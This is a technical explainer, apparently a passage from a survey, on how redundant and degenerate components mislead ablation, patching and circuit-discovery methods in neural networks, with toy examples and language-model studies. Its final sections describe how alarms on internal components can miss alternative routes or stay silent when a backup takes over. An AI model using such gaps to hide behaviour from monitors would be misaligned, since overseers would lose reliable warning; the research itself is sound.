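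Networks can contain such chains too, which is another reason for null results. One component may shape a later one that matters, even though removing the first hardly affects the output. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. A previous study had found a circuit with a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit didn't show how the model computes that feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature instead of the model's output, and found features earlier in the network that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. But measuring every local effect also turns up many irrelevant features, such as ones that respond to citations in square brackets.

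### Changing other things first

In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed repairing the test by allowing other factors to be held at altered values. In the OR network, if we hold B at 0, removing A changes the output from 1 to 0, so A counts as a cause. B also counts, because removing it has the same effect when A is held at 0. C still doesn't count, because it makes no difference whatever values A and B have.

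We have to limit the values at which other components can be held, or the test will count components that did nothing as causes. In the pre-emption network, removing B changes the verdict once A is missing, although B output 0 in the original run. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Halpern's modified definition from 2015, which allows other factors to be held only at their actual values. If we hold B at its actual value of 0, removing A changes the verdict, so A is the cause and B is not. Experimenters do the same thing when they freeze backup heads while removing the heads those back up.

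In the OR network, holding B at its actual value of 1 doesn't show that A alone is a cause, because the output stays at 1 without A. Under the modified definition, the cause is the pair {A, B}, and each neuron is only part of it. Tests with altered values are useful for finding components that could carry the behaviour, and tests with actual values for finding those that did on this input.

Philosophers still dispute the repair. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that both main theories in this tradition violate a reasonable constraint on how to treat such cases.

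A component's importance can also be measured by how many other changes are needed before removing it matters. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) defines the *responsibility* of a classifier's input feature as 1/(1 + c), where c is the smallest number of other features that must change before this one makes a difference. Applied to removals, the formula gives A and B a responsibility of ½ each, while a component whose removal alone changes the output scores 1. If a network is k-robust relative to H, no member of H can score above 1/(k + 1), because at least k others must be missing before its removal matters. A component can therefore have a low score and still belong to a group that the behaviour needs. Responsibility is also intractable to compute in general, even for binary features.

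### Whether trained networks are like this

Mueller describes how overdetermination could arise in a trained network. Two neurons feed a third whose output levels off, and either one alone can bring that output close to its maximum. Removing one of the two then lowers the output only slightly.

Graded measurements can show even a slight drop, but Mueller argues that this doesn't avoid the problem because researchers usually apply a cut-off and discard everything below it. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

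Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect. A more recent candidate is the set of six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing any one of them did almost nothing, but the experiment can't rule out compensation.

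A null result alone does not establish redundancy, because removing an irrelevant component would also change nothing. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing a single unit that seemed to separate grammatical words from content words had a negligible effect on predictions. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends simultaneously removing the feature from all the units that carry it. The case for redundancy depends on other evidence, such as the paper's finding that removing whole blocks did more damage than the separate removals predicted.

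### False negatives from fast approximations

Even testing components one at a time can take too much compute. Researchers often use activation patching (resample ablation with a contrasting prompt), which takes one run per component. DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion components to test if each neuron counts separately at each position in a 1,024-token prompt. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates a gradient for each component, which is the rate at which the final score responds to tiny changes in that component's output. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the change in the component's output between the two runs.

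Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which this estimate can be close to zero when patching has a large effect:

- **Saturation.** Suppose the score is min(1, a) and a is 3. Small changes in a do nothing, so the estimate is 0, but setting a to 0 lowers the score by 1. Attention weights often level off in this way.
- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component adds 10 to the score directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the method overestimates the indirect part by 10%, it calculates 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

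Kramár and colleagues deal with saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components, which gives a statistical upper bound on the size of any effect they may have missed.

These corrections bring the estimates closer to the effects of single patches, but single patches can themselves miss redundant components. In the OR network, even a perfect approximation would assign A and B each an effect of 0. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that later components can compensate for a patch and produce further false negatives that their evaluation doesn't count. They suggest that blocking gradients through later layers may catch some of these false negatives.

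*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) improves the approximation. It traces most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, rather than to the patched component's own curve, and adds a correction based on the gradient's rate of change. A version that takes five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. In the saturation example, a single correction still gives 0 because the curve is flat at a = 3. Five steps give 0.6 because the last one starts below the flat region. But the method's guarantee covers only components patched independently, and the number of extra calculations needed to measure how n components interact grows with n².

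*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect patching measures for a component includes interactions with the states of other components. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, patching either missed components that matter only under certain conditions or overstated their effects. Changing the estimator or testing larger units can remove some of these errors, but each remedy introduces other predictable failures.

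A correct ranking of components by importance can also look wrong if removing each one alone has little effect. In Ye's small transformers, some early components ranked highly when scored by gradients. Removing any one of them did little damage, but removing them together did a great deal. Ye describes these components as overvalued, but their high ranking may have been partly right.

### Four remedies on one example

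Suppose a network has four neurons that each output 1, and its score is

score = 8 − 8 × max(0, 1 − A − B) + 2D.

The full score is 10 points. Either neuron A or neuron B is enough to supply 8 of them, D supplies the other 2, and C has no effect. The table shows how many points four methods attribute to each neuron, including the usual one of removing a single neuron at a time.

| Neuron | Removed alone | Removed after B | Restored alone | Shapley value |
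|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 0 | not applicable | 8 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Single removal ranks D first and cannot distinguish A from C. Their outputs and gradients don't distinguish them either, because both neurons output 1 and have a gradient of 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves more generally that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same output, gradient and single-removal effect.

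Of the six pairs of neurons, only A and B have a larger effect when removed together than the sum of their separate effects, 8 points instead of 0. Testing every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 runs per input. If a third neuron could also supply the 8 points, removing any two of the three would change nothing, so testing pairs would miss them all. Removing larger groups reveals such cases but doesn't show which members matter. For example, we lose 8 points by removing A, B and C together, although C contributes nothing.

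When the backup, B, is disabled first, removing A lowers performance by 8 points. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks components by how much their effect grows after a chosen set is removed. D's effect stays at 2 points, so it doesn't raise D's rank. If the chosen set is the three name movers in GPT-2 small, ranking the other 141 heads takes 284 runs per prompt.

The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation. The figure fell to 40% when the experimenters started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the researcher has to know which components to disable. A third path would still hide A unless the researcher disabled both that path and B. The results were also weaker beyond the known backups. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of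 repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

**Restoring components.** Mueller also recommends the opposite experiment, which starts with the behaviour absent and restores one component's normal output. In the example, restoring A or B alone adds 8 points. The experiment takes only one run per component and still works if there are ten interchangeable paths.

Restoring one component at a time fails when two are both necessary, because neither does anything without the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore combine restoring with removal in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They classify a connection as part of an OR gate if only restoring reveals it, as part of an AND gate if only removal does, and as additive if both do. In GPT-2 small, removing one connection from a supposed OR gate had little effect, as expected. The OR gates also mostly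 joined components with the same function.

Their analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, and the classification can be wrong if the two searches select very different numbers of connections. It can also miss a dormant backup. In the pre-emption network, for example, B's normal output is 0, so restoring it does nothing.

**Averaging over many removals.** The Shapley value comes from the theory of dividing a payoff among cooperating players. To calculate it, we remove the components one by one, record how much the score falls at each step, and average each component's falls over all possible orders. In half of the orders, A is removed before B and the score doesn't change. In the other half, A is removed after B and the score falls by 8, so A's Shapley value is 4. The values of the four components add up to 10, the whole score.

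Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of components, which is feasible only for very small groups. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) does this for the three inputs of an attention head. For larger groups, researchers sample orderings of the components, and 1,000 orderings of 144 heads take about 144,000 runs per input. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) introduced a faster sampling method that focuses on finding the largest values. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, an image classifier.

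But an average conceals how components work together. Suppose A and B jointly account for 8 points in three different networks:

| Arrangement | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Each adds 4 points | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Both are necessary | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The networks have identical Shapley values, although only the first is 1-robust relative to {A, B}. Redundancy also lowers the value of each redundant neuron. If eight neurons could each supply the 8 points alone, each would get a value of 1, and D would rank above all of them.

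Positive and negative effects can cancel completely. In the XOR network on x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, removing v₂ changes the output regardless of which other components are missing. The output changes from 0 to 1 half the time and from 1 to 0 the other half, so the Shapley value of v₂ is 0.

Measuring components in pairs preserves more information about how they interact than scoring each one alone. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 45 pairs of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small. One induction head belonged to both the most redundant pair and the pair whose members most depended on working together. A single score for that head could not express both relationships. Pairwise measurements can still miss interactions among three or more heads.

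### When a removal does too much damage

A large effect can also mislead. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model. *Deletion* removes information the model uses, and only this kind of harm shows that the component normally helps. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, for instance by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by producing a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

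To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage on average across a set of inputs. No constant carries information about the particular input, so they attribute any extra damage from other constants to spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks on name completion. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean. So about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component may come from inserting the zero rather than from losing the component's information.

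Replacing a component's output with the least damaging constant can also hide a real contribution. If every test input to the OR network is 1, that constant is 1 for both A and B, so replacing both appears harmless even though the constants are supplying the answer. The test inputs have to vary in whatever the component is supposed to detect.

Values taken from real inputs can also combine into an unnatural state. For example, the outputs of two neurons might always stay within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). If we take the first neuron's value from an input that gives (1, 0) and the second's from one that gives (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside that range at a distance of 1.41. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such combinations must eventually occur for almost any shape of natural range,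 and they measured similar shifts under three common methods.

Many of these shifts are harmless because later layers don't respond to them, but others can activate pathways that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct examples in which such a pathway produces exactly the output the experimenter predicted. The same mechanism could produce a false null result if an unnatural value activated a substitute that the network never uses in normal operation.

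Li and Subramani's results suggest that zero ablation isn't always more damaging than mean ablation. For one method of finding circuits, their measure of how much a task depends on its circuit averaged 0.59 under mean ablation and 0.56 under zero ablation. But even when the two ablations give similar results, spoofing can't be ruled out, because both may insert misleading information.

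## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

If a network is 1-robust relative to H, no member of H belongs to every sufficient circuit. Removing any one member leaves the output unchanged, so the rest of the network is a sufficient circuit that excludes it. (The exception is a component that carries the only path from input to output, because the definition doesn't cover its removal.) If the network is k-robust, for any k members of H some sufficient circuit excludes all of them. A necessary circuit shares at least one component with every sufficient circuit, so a necessary circuit inside H must have at least k + 1 members.

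Suppose a network has three neurons, E, F and G, that each output 1. Its output neuron computes the total 2E + F + G − 1 and outputs 1 if the total is positive. Here the total is 3, so the output is 1. The output stays the same if any one of the three neurons is removed, but not if E and F are both removed, because the total is then 0. E alone is enough to produce an output of 1, and so are F and G together. These two circuits share none of the three neurons.

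In a diagram, Adolfi and colleagues describe necessary circuits as the units shared by all minimal sufficient circuits, but their formal definition requires only that every sufficient circuit contain at least one unit from the necessary circuit. E and F together form a necessary circuit here, although neither unit is in every sufficient circuit.

If a network's behaviour isn't monotone, its sufficient circuits may have no component in common even when the network is not 1-robust. In the XOR network, for example, v₁ alone is a sufficient circuit, and so are v₂ and v₄ together.

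### Easier to find, harder to call the explanation

Adolfi and colleagues point out that redundancy makes a circuit easier to find but harder to interpret. Suppose any one of ten neurons is enough to produce a behaviour. Of the 1,024 subsets of those neurons, 1,023 work, so a random guess will almost certainly find a sufficient circuit. But each of the ten neurons on its own is then an equally good explanation. If the behaviour instead needs all ten neurons, only one of the 1,024 subsets works, so there is only one candidate explanation.

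A behaviour's robustness level sets a minimum number of sufficient circuits. If a behaviour is 3-robust relative to 26 attention heads, it has at least 2,952 of them: the full network and the 2,951 networks that remain after removing one, two or three of the heads. Most of these contain superfluous parts, so researchers usually look for smaller ones.

A *quasi-minimal* circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a component whose removal makes the circuit fail. Adolfi and colleagues prove that a computer can always find one in polynomial time. The halving search described earlier always succeeds because the full network reproduces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't.

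With the order G, E, F, the method returns the circuit {E, F}, whose breaking point is E. F is unnecessary because E is enough on its own.

Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed results of ACDC, a widely used program for finding circuits. ACDC tests a network's connections one at a time and drops any whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the problems Adolfi and colleagues prove hard, such as finding a minimal circuit of limited size. But it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary so much with the task and the settings.

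Hadad and colleagues define an intermediate grade, the *locally minimal* circuit, which fails if any single member is removed. Finding one can require repeated passes through the network, with up to 595 tests for 34 components, compared with 34 tests for a single pass. The result can still be far from minimal. In the XOR network, removing one component at a time eliminates only v₆, whatever the order, and leaves a circuit of five nodes. Removing any of those five breaks the circuit, although v₁ alone would be enough.

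### The order of removal

A circuit is *minimal* if removing any combination of its members breaks the behaviour. For a monotone behaviour, such as the verdict of the network with E, F and G, a single greedy pass always ends at a minimal circuit, but which one depends on the order in which the pass tries to remove neurons. The table shows the output neuron's total at each attempted removal. The program restores a neuron if the total falls to 0 or below.

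| Order | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Circuit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, F, G | 1, E stays out | 0, F goes back | 0, G goes back | F and G |
| G, E, F | 2, G stays out | 0, E goes back | 1, F stays out | E |

The two orders that start with E lead to the circuit of F and G together, and the other four lead to E alone. Both circuits are minimal, but only E is the smallest. Two researchers running the same program on the same network could therefore report circuits that share no removable neurons, and each could confirm that their own circuit needs every one of its parts.

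Researchers also cannot easily find out how many other circuits exist. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting the sufficient circuits of limited size for one input is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. In the CLIQUE network from the first section, each group of k mutual acquaintances corresponds to exactly one circuit of the permitted size, so counting the circuits would count the groups. A fast method for a #P-complete problem could also be used to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy quickly, including the Σ₂ᵖ problems about all possible inputs.

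Counting minimal circuits can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a network has one removable neuron per person and outputs 1 as long as the people whose neurons remain include at least one member of every acquainted pair. Its minimal circuits are the minimal vertex covers of the acquaintance graph, and one greedy pass finds one. The network for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan has only three, but counting minimal vertex covers is #P-complete in general. They can also be very numerous. If 100 people form 50 separate pairs who know only each other, there are 2⁵⁰ minimal covers, or about 10¹⁵.

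### Tens of thousands of accounts of one small network

In very small networks, researchers can count the competing explanations directly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They asked whether exactly one explanation of how it does so meets the usual standards of interpretability research. They call this property *identifiability*, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

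The team tested two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute. An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. The team then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by dividing its output values into those that stand for 0 and those that stand for 1. They found 45,543 consistent readings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

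The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that implements it. XOR can be computed as "p or q, but not both", or as "p without q, or q without p", and the two algorithms have different intermediate steps. To test a proposed match, the team set an intermediate step to the value it takes on another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two outputs matched. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Even with this stricter causal test, they could not determine which algorithm the network uses, or where it does so.

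As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

The circuits disagree somewhat less than their number suggests, because a circuit could count as perfect even if it included components it didn't need. The network with E, F and G has five sufficient circuits by this standard, but only two are minimal. Unneeded components can't explain the two algorithms, though.

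It is less clear how far these results apply to larger networks, which usually perform more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. But they also trained a much larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers. Each of these circuits, combined with everything in the earlier layers, forms a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

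### How much circuits vary in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a discovery method repeatedly and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC 75 times in total on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sequence of six words, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words of the sequence again, and the model had to predict the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. Each model had three runs in each of these five conditions, with fresh words for each run.

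The experimenters measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two runs on the same band gave an average overlap of about 0.8 in the smallest model but less than 0.4 in the largest. Changing the band lowered these figures by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the largest model, 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs on the same band.

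Yet the circuits worked about equally well, and each was about as accurate on the words from another run of the same band as on its own. The experimenters think the circuits varied because, much as in the small example, many connections are individually dispensable and small differences in the input determine which ones a greedy program keeps. They also trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components. Their method detected the difference, so it can recognise separate mechanisms when they exist.

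Circuits from different bands were not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but circuits found with common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The experimenters attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero, so none had a complete alternative outside it that still worked after the removal. The circuits overlap, unlike E and its alternative, F and G together.

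How different two circuits look also depends on whether researchers compare components or the connections between them. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. Accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when the experimenters also restored every other outgoing connection of the components involved. Researchers may therefore see a single circuit when they compare whole components, but many when they compare connections.

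Comparisons between discovery methods are harder to interpret. EAP-IG, which ranks connections by their gradients, found circuits whose overlap with ACDC's was between 0.28 and 0.60. But in the three largest models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered at most 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered at least 79%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing a circuit that works with one that doesn't. *MechRL* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the same target for how closely each method's circuit must match the model. On nine of ten behaviours, ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the target, often several times smaller than those from a trained search program.

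The circuit found also depends on the method's settings and the prompts. Raising or lowering ACDC's threshold by one step changed the size of the Pythia circuits by a factor of two to three. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes giving every connection a graded score instead of using a threshold to class it as in or out. Anani and colleagues cite a study by Méloux's group in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits EAP-IG found. Such differences may sometimes reflect real differences in how the model processes the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work on name completion in which circuits traced prompt by prompt fell into families according to the sentence template, and the same attention head could carry different signals in different families.

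### Identical parts and different parts

Biologists use *redundancy* in a narrower sense, for identical parts that do the same job, as a person's two kidneys do. They use *degeneracy* when structurally different parts do the same job. The genetic code is degenerate because different three-letter sequences can specify the same amino acid. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies the term *degeneracy* to circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable.

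In this vocabulary, the OR network is redundant because A and B are copies of each other. The network with E, F and G is degenerate because either a single neuron or a pair of neurons can produce the verdict. Trained models probably contain both redundancy and degeneracy, since only some of GPT-2 small's backup heads closely resemble the name movers.

The choice between circuits can matter more when their parts are degenerate than when they are copies. Swapping copies changes only where the computation happens, while swapping degenerate parts may also change the algorithm, as with the two ways of computing XOR.

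Exact copies of a circuit respond identically to every input, but circuits made of different parts may agree on the tested input and disagree on others. Suppose neuron A passes on input x₁, neuron B passes on input x₂, and the network outputs 1 if either is positive. When both inputs are 1, removing either neuron leaves the output unchanged. When only x₂ is 1, the output depends on B. Only a circuit containing both neurons is sufficient across all four combinations of inputs.

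### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers tacitly expect a behaviour to have one mechanistic explanation. This is appealing partly because people look for a single coherent account and find incompatible ones unsatisfying. Uniqueness also matters scientifically, because if two accounts of a network give different intermediate steps and both pass every test, the tests haven't established how the network reaches its answer.

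Choosing the smallest circuit would often leave a single candidate, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. In the example, this rule would select E and omit that F and G can produce the verdict without it. The researchers find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of a network's internal states and causally justify whatever it leaves out. Such an explanation would have to include all three neurons and state that the verdict is 1 if E is on or if F and G are both on.

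A pragmatist would reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this defensible as long as researchers state what the explanation is for. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

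A third view is that researchers should study the whole family of circuits, or whatever its members have in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running a discovery method several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. In every Pythia model except the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

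A majority vote across runs can fail when components are fully interchangeable. If any one of three neurons is enough to produce the behaviour and each appears in a third of the runs, the vote discards all three and the remaining circuit doesn't work. Anani and colleagues' certified circuits could fail in the same way, because they leave out any component that the discovery method selects only some of the time.

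Describing the whole family avoids this, and the description can be short even when the family is huge. "At least one person from each of the 50 pairs" covers all 10¹⁵ minimal circuits in the earlier example. But nobody has a general method for finding such descriptions in large models.

### Editing a behaviour

The best view to use in practice depends on the task. Suppose an engineer wants to switch a behaviour on. If E, F and G are all 0 on some input, the output neuron's total is −1 and the verdict is 0. Forcing E to 1 raises the total to 1 and changes the verdict. Forcing both F and G to 1 has the same effect. As the pragmatist would expect, the engineer can use either circuit without knowing about the other.

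Deleting a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour may not switch the behaviour off. E alone can produce the verdict, and so can F and G together, so deleting either circuit leaves the other to produce it, even though each passes every test of sufficiency and minimality. To switch the verdict off, the engineer needs to delete a breaking set, such as E and F. For a monotone behaviour, a breaking set contains at least one member of every sufficient circuit, so whether a set qualifies depends on all the sufficient circuits.

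Discovery methods that delete one component at a time are poorly suited to finding all the components an engineer would have to remove to eliminate a behaviour. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that these methods can miss backup components.

A component that belonged to every circuit would be an ideal target, since removing it would be enough to stop the behaviour. For a monotone behaviour, an engineer can look for such a component by removing each component alone. If the network is 1-robust relative to H, the engineer will find none in H.

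Necessary circuits are the next best target. Adolfi and colleagues recommend them because removing one disables every sufficient circuit, even in a highly redundant network. Unfortunately, they also prove that finding a small one is hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a necessary circuit within any constant factor of the smallest possible size, such as twice or ten times as large. (This leaves aside the input and output neurons, which a circuit usually can't do without.)

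### Monitoring a component

An engineer may prefer to leave a behaviour in place and watch one component for a warning that the behaviour is about to occur. This can work even when components are redundant. In the OR network, A outputs 1 whenever the verdict is 1, so an alarm on A would catch every case, even though the network would give the same verdicts without A.

An alarm on A fails in the degenerate version, where A and B respond to different inputs. When only x₂ is 1, the verdict is 1 but A is inactive. An engineer who tested only inputs on which both are active would miss this, because A is a sufficient circuit on each of them and would look like a perfect warning sign. A reliable alarm has to cover every route that can produce the behaviour on any input, so the engineer again needs to know the family.

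Compensation causes a further problem, because a route can be inactive until something else changes. In the network where B computes max(0, x − A), at first an alarm on A works and one on B never goes off. If an engineer then disables A to remove the behaviour, B takes over and the behaviour continues. The alarm on A stays silent, so the edit seems to have worked. An alarm on the output neuron, which both routes feed, would still go off, but only as the behaviour occurs.
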